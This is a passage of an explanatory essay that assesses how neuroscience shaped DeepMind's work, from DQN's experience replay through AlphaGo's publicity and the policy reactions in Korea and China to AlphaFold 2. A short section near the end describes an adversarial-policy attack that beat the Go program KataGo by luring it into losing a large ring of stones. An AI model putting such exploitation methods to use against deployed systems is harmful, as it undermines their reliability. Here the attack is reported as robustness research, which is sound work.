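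The patients' scenes averaged 27.5 for richness on a scale from 0 to 60, while the healthy group's averaged 45.1. The patients could think of things that belonged in a scene, but they imagined fragments that didn't fit together in space. Giving one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells made no difference. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus may supply the setting into which people fit the details of both memories and imagined events.

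Five patients is a small group, and one of them imagined scenes as well as the healthy people did. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, compared him with a similar patient and found that the remaining hippocampal tissue was still active in both, which may explain the exception. Other researchers have challenged the link between hippocampal damage and trouble imagining, but *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reports that many more patients with this kind of damage have severe trouble imagining events. The link has held up fairly well, although neuroscientists still disagree about why it exists.

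The Australian team that questioned Hassabis's PhD findings in 2018 challenged a brain-scanning study, not the work on amnesia. In *Decoding Neuronal Ensembles in the Human Hippocampus* (2009), Hassabis and others reported that they could tell where someone was in a virtual room from scans of the hippocampus. This was surprising because the cells that track location are scattered through the hippocampus and few fire at once, so a scanner that measures large groups of cells should miss the pattern.

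Nolan, Vromen and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*, scanned 18 people while a program moved them through a virtual arena to one of two unmarked spots. Participants correctly identified the spot 96% of the time, but software could not identify it from the scans. The software could distinguish moving from resting in the same scans, so the equipment was working. The team also found that the 2009 analysis had wrongly treated overlapping patches of the brain as independent evidence. When they ran that analysis on random noise, it produced "significant" differences more than half the time, instead of the expected 5% or so.

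In the Queensland Brain Institute's *Finding the brain's 'inner GPS' cells proves elusive* (2018), Oliver Baumann said he and his colleagues had shown "conclusively" that this kind of scan cannot detect the cells. That claim is too strong for a single experiment with 18 people, but the statistical criticism is hard to rebut.

DQN, the Atari program, did not depend on the disputed scans. The criticism matters more for Hassabis's 2010 plan to discover the brain's algorithms partly through imaging. If a scan can't show where someone is standing, it is unlikely to reveal how a brain forms a concept. The amnesia study is sounder, but it shows which part of the brain matters for imagination, not the steps that part carries out, so an engineer could not have programmed much from either the scans or the amnesia study.

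### From pixels to a score

DQN is the best test of the brain's influence, because Hassabis had said in 2010 that programs should learn by replaying their experiences, and DQN did. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the first version. It worked like this:

1. The program takes the last four screens, turns them grey, then shrinks and crops them to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen would not show which way the ball was moving.
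2. A neural network turns these 28,224 numbers into one number for each move the game allows. Each is an estimate of the points the program can expect if it makes that move now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting for less.
3. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Sometimes it moves at random, so that it tries things it would otherwise never discover. Every move is random at the start, but only one in ten after a million frames.
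4. The game produces a new screen and perhaps a change in the score. The program stores what it saw, what it did, what it scored and what it saw next. It keeps the most recent million frames.
5. The program draws 32 of these stored experiences at random and uses them to correct the network.

For each stored experience, the program works out a target for its estimate:

target = r + γ × max Q(next screen)

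Here r is the reward for the move, Q is the network's estimate of a move's value, and "max" takes the highest estimate among the moves on the next screen. γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the network had valued moving left at 2. The move scored nothing, but it led to a screen where the best move is worth 3. If γ is 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so training raises the estimate slightly from 2 toward 2.7. After many corrections, the estimates for earlier moves reflect the points they help score later.

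The team used the same network design and settings for seven games. DQN beat all earlier programs on six of them and an expert human player on three. In the Stanford talk published by McDowell, Hassabis recalled that at first the program could not win a single point at Pong for what felt like six months, and that he wondered whether DeepMind was 10 or 20 years too early.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that the later version beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games it played. On more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level. They singled out replay as the most important feature behind these results. When the team switched replay off, the program played much worse.

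### Where replay came from

In 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis called replay "neurobiologically inspired". In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review for the journal *Neuron*, they and their colleagues wrote that theories about the brain's memory systems had "directly inspired" replay. According to these theories, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure. It then replays the event during sleep and rest, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually learns from it. Mixing old experiences with new ones stops new learning from wiping out what the brain already knows.

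But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was using "experience replay", under that name, long before DeepMind existed. In *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1991) tested it along with two other additions to reinforcement learning and found that they made programs learn faster and in many cases perform better in the end. In the fuller version, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) gave a practical reason for the work, that existing methods learned slowly.

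In their *Neuron* review, Hassabis and colleagues trace the brain theory to a 1995 paper and cite recordings of replay from 1996 onwards, so neither can have inspired Lin. The theory itself owed something to AI. They explain that it was an attempt to solve a known problem with artificial neural networks, which forget one task as they learn another.

Mnih and his six co-authors, who did not include Hassabis, also credited replay to earlier work when they introduced DQN, and justified it on engineering grounds. Replay let the program learn from each experience many times. Successive screens are so similar that learning from them in order is inefficient. A program that learns only from its current behaviour can also get stuck, because once it prefers moving left, most of what it sees is the result of moving left. Learning from random samples of past experience reduces both problems. The most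 similar earlier system they knew of was an engineering method that one of them, Martin Riedmiller, had invented.

Hassabis had recommended replay three years before the Atari paper, which suggests that DeepMind didn't just add the brain to the story afterwards. Most likely Lin supplied the method and neuroscience gave Hassabis a reason to expect it to matter. That reason could have helped a small company with little money choose among many techniques. Still, Riedmiller and the others had good enough reasons to use replay without knowing anything about the hippocampus.

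DQN's replay is also much cruder than the brain's. It picks experiences at random, while the hippocampus seems to favour those that led to large rewards. A later version of DQN did better by giving some experiences priority, and Hassabis and his co-authors present this prioritizing as another parallel with the brain. The idea also had an engineering precedent. In 2013 the Atari team had already suggested favouring the experiences a program could learn most from, and compared this to an existing technique called prioritized sweeping.

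### Better examples from the *Neuron* review

The review starts from the idea that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. It therefore makes sense to study the brain, which does work. Hassabis and his co-authors think studying the brain can suggest new algorithms and give researchers more confidence in ones they already have. If a method performs badly in a computer but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to persist with it.

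This is sensible advice, but it makes the brain's usefulness hard to test. The authors treat biology as "a guide, not a strict requirement", so a match with the brain counts in a method's favour, but a mismatch need not count against it. For example, many researchers considered backpropagation, the algorithm that trains almost all neural networks, biologically implausible because of the way it sends errors backwards through the network, but engineers used it anyway.

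Much of neuroscience's influence also long predates DeepMind. Researchers built the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s to imitate the brain. DQN uses a type of network inspired by recordings from the visual cortex published in 1959. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of experiments on how animals learn that one signal predicts another. Every AI laboratory inherited these ideas, so they aren't evidence that Hassabis's training gave DeepMind anything other laboratories lacked.

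DeepMind's work on forgetting is a stronger case for neuroscience's influence. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a DQN network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. Training it on a second game would change the connections it needed for the first. Neuroscientists had found that when an animal learns a task, some of the connections between its brain cells grow and stay larger as it learns other things. When researchers reversed the growth, the animal forgot the task.

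In 2017, a DeepMind team introduced a method called elastic weight consolidation, which protects a network's connections in a similar way. It estimates how important each connection was to the first task, then makes the important ones harder to change. If a connection had a strength of 0.8 after the first task, the method pulls it back towards 0.8 during the second, like a spring that is stiffer for more important connections. This let one network learn several tasks without growing. The brain research came before the method, and the resemblance between them is quite specific.

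Another good case is episodic control, which DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis, published in 2016. Neuroscientists had argued in 2007 that an animal with little experience of a place does best to repeat whatever worked before. The DeepMind program stored the best result it had achieved from each Atari screen. When it reached a new screen, it looked up the most similar ones and chose the move that had led to the best results. It learned much faster than DQN at first, as the theory predicted.

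These successes are real but fairly narrow. The review acknowledges that neuroscience has rarely given AI a finished solution and has more often raised useful questions. A shorter version for DeepMind's website, *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), also credits new statistical methods and faster computers for recent progress.

Seven years after DeepMind began, the review still listed imagination, the subject of Hassabis's best-known research, as future work. DQN chose its moves by reacting to the screen and could not simulate what might happen next. Hassabis and his co-authors thought AI researchers could learn from how the hippocampus helps people plan, but they wrote that nobody was certain how the brain starts such a simulation.

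### When AI explained the brain

Two later DeepMind projects show how hard it can be to tell whether neuroscience is helping AI or AI is helping neuroscience. The first concerned grid cells, which fire when an animal reaches any of the points of a regular triangular grid across its surroundings. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to track its position from its speed and direction. Some of its units developed patterns like those of grid cells, and a program that used the network learned to take shortcuts through virtual mazes. This seemed to show that grid cells arise naturally in a system that has to find its way around.

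Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that conclusion in their 2022 paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained many networks with different settings and found that networks could learn to track position without developing grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended on the researchers' choices, especially how they represented location in the answers they trained the network to give. If so, the researchers' knowledge of the brain had helped produce the grid cells. The navigation program still worked, but its success is weak evidence that the brain works the same way.

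A resemblance to the brain may also have nothing to do with how a network performs its task. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* describes image-processing networks with units that resembled several of the brain's navigation cells. After the researchers removed the units with the strongest resemblance, they could still determine the location from the remaining units.

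The second project was about dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal rewards. Neuroscientists already knew that some dopamine cells behave much like the error signal in reinforcement learning, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. The standard method learns only the average reward for each situation. DeepMind researchers had improved on it by having programs learn the whole range of possible rewards, and in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for evidence of the same kind of learning in recordings from mice.

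The researchers found that dopamine cells differ in how large a reward must be to raise their activity rather than lower it. Suppose a mouse gets either one drop of juice or nine, with equal chances. One cell might respond as if three drops were normal, and another as if seven were. If the mouse then got five drops instead, the first cell's activity would rise and the second's would fall. Together, such cells carry information about the range of rewards as well as the average.

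This is a better result for neuroscience than the grid-cell result because it came from measurements of real brains. It also gave the AI method the kind of support that the *Neuron* review had called for. But the method already worked in computers, so the study is evidence that AI helped DeepMind understand the brain rather than that the brain helped it build AI.

### After the transformer

Hassabis and his co-authors predicted in July 2017 that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" to AI. Gemini, however, is built on the transformer, which researchers at Google had published a month earlier. The researchers designed it to translate text and did not model it on the brain.

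Hassabis could still claim some credit for neuroscience, because transformers rely on a process called attention. The *Neuron* review counts attention among the ideas AI took from the brain, and mentions its use in translation programs from 2014, forerunners of the transformer. Attention picks out what is relevant in both brains and transformers, but it works quite differently in each. The review describes visual attention in the brain as moving from one place to another instead of processing everything in parallel. A standard transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another in parallel, which suits modern computer chips very well.

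At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis said that the success of transformers with language was "probably the only surprise to me" on the scientific side in 15 years. He was struck that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the real world or a simulation. He suggested that language may contain more information about the world than linguists thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers may pass on some of their own experience.

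DeepMind, whose Atari program had learned entirely by acting, was very surprised by how much a simple design could do with enough text and computing power. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. If they thought AGI needed the kind of deeper insights they hoped to get from the brain, that belief may have made them slower to see what a simple design could do.

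The brain may matter again for things transformers do badly, such as learning new skills over a long period, which both Hassabis and Legg expect of an AGI. A person can learn to drive without forgetting how to swim. DeepMind was already trying to give neural networks this ability when it developed elastic weight consolidation, so it has taken a goal and some partial methods from the brain, but no complete solution.

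### Proof, inspiration or blueprint?

The brain's most solid contribution was as evidence that AGI is possible. Hassabis and his co-authors called it "the only existing proof" that general intelligence can exist, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence is beyond any physical system. But everyone else had the same proof, and an investor in 2010 could not have used it to work out whether DeepMind was five years early or fifty.

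The brain was moderately useful as inspiration. It led fairly directly to elastic weight consolidation and episodic control, and it probably made Hassabis more confident in replay. Without it, DeepMind could still have built DQN from Lin's technique, Riedmiller's earlier system and existing neural networks.

The case for the brain as a blueprint is weak, and Hassabis's language has become more modest. In 2010 he told the Kurzweil Library that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint", but by 2026 he was describing neuroscience as "inspiration for algorithmic ideas". He had mainly hoped to find the brain's algorithm for getting from perceptions to concepts. Today's AI models can do much of this, but they learned it from enormous amounts of data, without anyone first discovering how the brain does it.

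## AlphaGo and what the public was told about it

AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous, combined neural networks and reinforcement learning with a search method that Go programmers already used. It owed little to new discoveries about the brain. Tens of millions of people watched it play, and Hassabis used the attention to tell them what DeepMind was for. AlphaGo therefore lets us compare what the company had built with what it said it was building, and see which part of its message governments acted on.

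### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every way a game might go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explained how AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network. A "policy network" proposes promising moves, so the program can skip most of the others. A "value network" estimates who is likely to win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end.

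The team trained the networks in stages:

1. The policy network learned to predict expert players' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It got 57% right in positions it had not seen before, while the best earlier system managed 44%.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing along the way. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
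3. The improved copy then played millions of games against itself. The team took one position from each of 30 million games and trained the value network to predict the winner. When they had used many positions from the same human games, the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo used the networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations. In each simulation, the program follows the moves with the highest score. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is:

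score = Q + P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the program has tried it. Suppose move A has an average result of 0.50 and a probability of 0.5, and the program has tried it nine times. Its score is 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. Move B has a lower average, 0.48, and a lower probability, 0.2, but the program has tried it only once. Its score is 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, so the program tries B next. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the average result counts for more.

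AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of each simulated line in two ways. The value network estimated the outcome, and a much cruder but faster network played the game to the end. The program averaged the two results, so an estimate of 0.6 and a lost playout (−1) would give −0.2. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

The search worked better with the original policy network than with the improved copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of good moves, while the copy had learned to focus on the single best one. So AlphaGo still depended on human experience at this stage.

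In *AlphaGo*, a post for Google's research blog, Silver and Hassabis (2016) called AlphaGo's search "much more human-like" than Deep Blue's and wrote that the program played out the rest of the game "in its imagination". The comparison came naturally to Hassabis, who had studied imagination. But the strongest Go programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaGo's advance was to guide that search with neural networks.

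### Four games to one

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match in London. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul for a prize of $1 million. Lee had won 18 world titles, although Ke Jie of China was by then ranked first in the world. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, according to the daily log in Hassabis's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

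The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in game two. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help win the game. In its post on the result, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It attributed the figure only to "our data", but the number very probably came from the policy network, which had learned from human games to assign a probability to every legal move.

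The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. The network assigns most of the probability to a handful of moves, so in many positions plenty of terrible moves must be just as unlikely. Move 37 was impressive because AlphaGo's search favoured it even though human players would almost never have considered it.

Google gave Lee's move 78 in game four the same odds as AlphaGo's move 37, 1 in 10,000, so by DeepMind's own measure the two moves were equally original. AlphaGo replied to move 78 with a mistake and lost the game.

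An improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes how Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The game was probably less close than the margin made it look, because AlphaGo's training had rewarded it only for winning, whatever the margin, so it would give up points to make a win more certain.

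### Learning without human games

Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started with random moves, trained only by playing itself and became stronger than the versions that had beaten Lee and Ke. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Starting from the rules alone, it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. It beat the leading chess and shogi programs, Stockfish and Elmo, as well as AlphaGo Zero.

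AlphaZero is better evidence of generality than AlphaGo because it used one learning method to beat specialist programs at both chess and shogi. Programmers had spent decades building human knowledge of the games into those programs, and according to the AlphaZero paper, both games suited AlphaGo's type of network less well than Go did.

But AlphaZero is a general way of producing specialists. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, so each game needed its own separately trained network. The claim about the method also became broader over time. The 2017 paper tested AlphaZero on three games, but in a post for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that it had taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game", meaning any game in which both players can see everything.

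### AGI, science and danger in the publicity

DeepMind's first public account of AlphaGo did not mention AGI. In *AlphaGo*, the launch post on Google's main blog, Hassabis (2016) emphasised that the program used general-purpose methods instead of hand-written rules. He hoped they could "one day" help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". The *Nature* paper by Silver and colleagues was more cautious and did not mention curing diseases. Quartz's *Google's AI just cracked the game that supposedly no computer could beat* quotes the paper's conclusion, in which they hoped for human-level performance in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains".

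The language was grander in Seoul, where Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's executive chairman, told a ballroom full of journalists before the match that it was "a great day for humanity", as the American Go E-Journal reported. He said people would be smarter and the world would be a better place. Hassabis talked mostly about Go's elegance and its long history as a challenge for AI.

The post published after the match brought up AGI. According to Google, DeepMind's founders had set out to create general-purpose AI that could eventually help with problems such as climate change and disease diagnosis. But the post called the victory "one small, albeit significant, step" and said researchers were "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly do the full range of intellectual tasks. This was a fair description of AlphaGo, and more modest than much of the press coverage.

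None of these posts mentioned any danger from AI. Viewers raised it themselves, mostly as a joke. CIO's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo AI system wins first round* quotes the YouTube chat message "Save world Lee Sedol", while another viewer counted down the minutes to the end of mankind. When AlphaZero came out, the DeepMind researcher Julian Schrittwieser told Stetka, writing for *Scientific American*, that he saw it as "a tool for humans to use".

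Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* follows the players and DeepMind's team through the preparations and the match. It spends far more time on how they felt about the games than on what AI might do later, and it probably did more to make people like AlphaGo than to explain AGI.

The post's omission of human extinction doesn't prove that DeepMind's founders had stopped worrying about it. A post about a board game would be a strange place to raise the subject, and in January 2017 Hassabis sat on a panel about superintelligence at the Asilomar conference in California. But the post did mention climate change, which is equally unrelated to Go, so DeepMind was willing to discuss the distant future with a huge audience and chose to talk about science rather than extinction.

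That choice also suited Google, because the publicity made it look good and helped DeepMind justify its cost. Hodson calls AlphaGo "a PR coup". The science message fits both the account in which Hassabis's interest in discovery shaped the company and the one in which DeepMind told people what was useful to it.

Hassabis has become more certain over time about the connection between AlphaGo and science. In January 2016 he hoped the methods might one day help scientists, and the post after the match said the result "bodes well" for other problems. In the anniversary post he wrote that he "knew the moment we won" that the technology was ready for science. He may well have felt that in Seoul, but his published statements that year were much more tentative.

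### Where the audience figures come from

Most accounts of the match give an audience of either 200 million or 280 million people, and both figures come from the company that staged it.

Power (2016), in *The Power Report*, a column for American Go players, attributed the larger figure, 280 million, to Google about five weeks after the match. It was an estimate of the cumulative live audience for all five games, including YouTube and internet and television broadcasts in East Asia. A cumulative audience normally counts a person once for each game they watched, so the number of people could have been anywhere from 56 million, if everyone watched all five games, to 280 million, if nobody watched more than one. Hodson left out that the figure was cumulative and wrote that 280 million people had watched. *The World of Chinese* reported that all 280 million people watched move 37 live, and placed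 the move in the wrong game.

The smaller figure comes from DeepMind. In May 2017, Fox Business' *China's Great Firewall Leaves Google With a Dry Stream During Man-vs.-Machine Showdown* attributed an estimate of 200 million viewers to DeepMind's website, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page still says "over 200 million people". DeepMind does not explain how it got the number. It may have tried to remove repeat viewers from the 280 million, which would mean the average viewer watched 1.4 games. The figure may also have been confused with the 200 million page views that Google reported for a hashtag about the match on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

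The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report puts the peak audience for the first game on DeepMind's own English-language YouTube stream at 99,896. If the total audience figures are even roughly right, nearly everyone watched through Asian broadcasters and websites, with local commentators. Most of these viewers may never have seen Hassabis's posts about climate change and AGI.

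### From Go to general intelligence

Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times. Go's fixed rules and clear winners made it easy for AlphaGo to practise.

Medicine has neither advantage. Nobody can write down all the rules of the human body or treat the same patient a million times to see what happens, and doctors may disagree about whether a longer life with worse side effects is a better outcome. Playing Go brilliantly does not show that a program could learn in these conditions.

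DeepMind did reuse the idea of guiding a search with neural networks. In the anniversary post, Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a program for proving mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Together with another DeepMind program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also mentions AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code and found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers central to neural networks. These are real successes outside games, but the problems share the features that made Go suitable. A computer can check a formal proof for errors and run a piece of code to see how well it works.

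Choosing a scientific hypothesis is less like Go. A game of Go has a clear winner when it ends, but it may take years of laboratory work to tell whether a hypothesis is right. DeepMind's "AI co-scientist" has several programs debate ideas. Hassabis reports that it reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is impressive, but the researchers had already done the experiments that showed the hypothesis was worth having.

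Hassabis says Gemini uses some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason. He now expects AGI to need specialised tools, AlphaGo's search and planning, and Gemini's understanding of the world. So AlphaGo seems to have supplied one useful part of a more general system, though more training would never have made AlphaGo itself general.

Later research also showed that a program could play Go far better than any human and still miss something an amateur would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an opponent by having it play a fixed version of KataGo repeatedly until it found weaknesses.

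The opponent beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet the opponent lost to amateurs. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not react in time. It lost 72% of the games even when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

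KataGo's developer later added examples of these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a modified attack that still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which was examining more than 65,000 positions per move.

These experiments did not involve AlphaGo itself, which DeepMind had retired after the Wuzhen match. However, Wang and colleagues cite a similar attack by other researchers that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, so the weakness is probably not unique to KataGo. The attack on KataGo was also somewhat unfair, because its designers could consult the network as often as they liked and practise against a fixed copy of it, which no opponent of a human champion can do. But a person who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo had to be retrained, and even that didn't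 help enough.

These results weaken the inference from "superhuman at Go" to "nearly intelligent in general". By playing itself, the program had learned to handle the positions that good players reach, but not to recognise an unusual threat that a person can work out from the rules, and unusual situations are common outside games.

### South Korea's AI fund

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, South Korea's government announced it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years. The plan included a research centre involving large companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said Koreans were lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught them the importance of AI before it was too late.

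Heads of government rarely name the cause of a policy so plainly. Still, officials could hardly have put together a five-year programme in two days, so they must have been working on some of it already. The match most likely affected the timing of the announcement and the attention the plan got, and perhaps its budget. Park also had a political reason to link her plan to the match, since everyone was talking about it.

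She was reacting to what AlphaGo could do and to the fear that Korean companies would fall behind. A Korean champion had lost in Seoul to a program owned by an American company. That would have been alarming even without DeepMind's hopes for climate science or the AI risk community's warnings.

### The match in Wuzhen and China's AI plan

The match against Ke Jie was also an opportunity for Google, which wanted to return to China after closing its search business there in 2010 over a censorship dispute. Chinese officials and Schmidt watched the first game, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune.

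Most people in China couldn't watch the match live. Censors ordered that "no website, without exception, may carry a livestream", according to a leaked notice that Slashdot's *China Censored Google's AlphaGo Match Against World's Best Go Player* quotes from the *Guardian*. Fox Business reports that plans for a Chinese stream fell through for unclear reasons. Sixth Tone reports that neither the state broadcaster nor the large video site Youku showed the match, and that dedicated fans followed it on websites that copied each move onto a virtual board.

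The government did not explain the ban. Some Chinese internet users suspected that Google's history with Beijing was behind it, according to Design World, while others may have thought officials wanted to spare the country a live defeat. The press coverage fits the suspicion about Google better, since Chinese newspapers could report that Ke had lost, but their brief reports left out Google's name. The *New York Times*, as quoted by the International Business Times, said officials cut off the streams "even as the official news media promoted the promise of artificial intelligence". The government seems to have objected to an American company winning on live television rather than to AI.

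In July 2017, less than two months after the Wuzhen match, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The match is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because a national plan of this size takes much longer to prepare. China's premier had already included AI in his annual report to the legislature that March, before the match.

The earlier match in Seoul is a more plausible influence. Some Chinese academics who advised the government have compared Lee's defeat to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. They were in a position to know, but they may have overstated the match's role because a single dramatic event makes a better story than months of committee work. China also had other reasons to act. The White House had published reports on AI in October 2016, and Chinese technology companies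 were already investing heavily. AlphaGo probably made AI seem more urgent to Chinese officials, but there is no good evidence that China would have gone without a plan if Lee had won.

The plan was mainly about economic growth, national security and competition with other countries. It also discussed risks, including job losses and threats to privacy, and called for AI to remain safe and controllable. But these were problems to manage while China caught up, and nothing in the plan suggests that fear of superintelligence was a reason for writing it.

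The publicity for AlphaGo, the demonstration that most clearly got governments' attention, left out the danger of AGI. This complicates the accusation that the AI risk community created the race for AGI by warning about it. The community had helped DeepMind find its first large investor, but officials in Seoul and Beijing were responding to a program that had beaten the best human players at Go.

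## AlphaFold and the claim that AGI is a tool for science

While officials in Seoul and Beijing saw AlphaGo as a reason to worry about foreign competition, Hassabis saw it as a sign that his team was ready for science. In Garfinkle's *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic’s $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare’s future* (2025), he says he had been waiting for a program that could win at Go and also invent new strategies. When AlphaGo did both, "that's when I knew we were ready to take on something like protein-folding". He said this nine years after the match, and he had sounded less certain in 2016. But DeepMind did go on to protein folding, and the result, AlphaFold, is its best evidence that AI can help scientists, though much weaker evidence that they need AGI.

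### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so its shape also matters to drug designers.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the protein's shape is much harder. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), finding a single shape can take months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out the shapes of about 150,000 proteins, less than 0.1% of those known.

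Scientists therefore wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence, but a computer can't try every possibility. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

DeepMind built two quite different programs under the name AlphaFold, and the second one made the breakthrough. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explained how it works:

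1. The program searches databases for related proteins, many from other species, and lines up their sequences in a table. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one, the protein may stop working unless the other changes too. Amino acids that tend to change together are therefore probably close together. The program also takes in the known shapes of a few related proteins, if there are any.
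2. A second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, describing how they lie relative to each other. A neural network passes information between the two tables through 48 blocks of calculations. It also considers amino acids in threes, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 units from C, then A can't be more than 11 units from C.
3. Another part of the network builds the shape. Every amino acid starts at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns each one. It may pull the chain apart for a while, which lets it correct one region without disturbing the others.
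4. The program feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, making four passes in all.
5. It gives 3D coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, along with a confidence score for each amino acid.

The confidence score is useful because it shows biologists which parts of a prediction to distrust. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains that laboratories had published after the program's training data cutoff. On average, a score of 90 corresponded to a measured accuracy of about 89 on the same 100-point scale.

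The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the protein shapes they work out. It then predicted shapes for about 350,000 more sequences. The team mixed the most confident predictions with the laboratory data and trained a new network from scratch. This is a little like AlphaGo learning from its own games, but the rules of Go determine who won, and nobody had checked these predictions in a laboratory.

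AlphaFold 2 otherwise owed little to AlphaGo's methods. It did not use tree search or reinforcement learning. According to Fortune (2025), DeepMind solved the problem with a transformer, the design behind Gemini. AlphaGo probably helped more by giving the team confidence and experience. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, also co-wrote the AlphaFold paper.

### The CASP contests of 2018 and 2020

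Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the teams have to predict them blind.

The first AlphaFold won in 2018. On the harder proteins it scored a total of 68.3, against 48.2 for the second-place team, according to the review *Before and after AlphaFold2*. It was still not accurate enough to replace laboratory work, and DeepMind started again with a completely different model.

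AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by 244.0 to 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Totals from different contests aren't directly comparable, so the physical error is a better guide. Excluding the worst-placed 5% of each protein, AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone within 0.96 ångströms of the laboratory result, while the next best method was off by 2.8. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 was still very accurate on 3,144 newer protein chains without a close relative in the training data, with a typical error of 1.46 ångströms.

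AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the program was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. Jumper and colleagues also said that they had addressed only the "structure prediction component" of the folding problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it.

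### What biologists did with it

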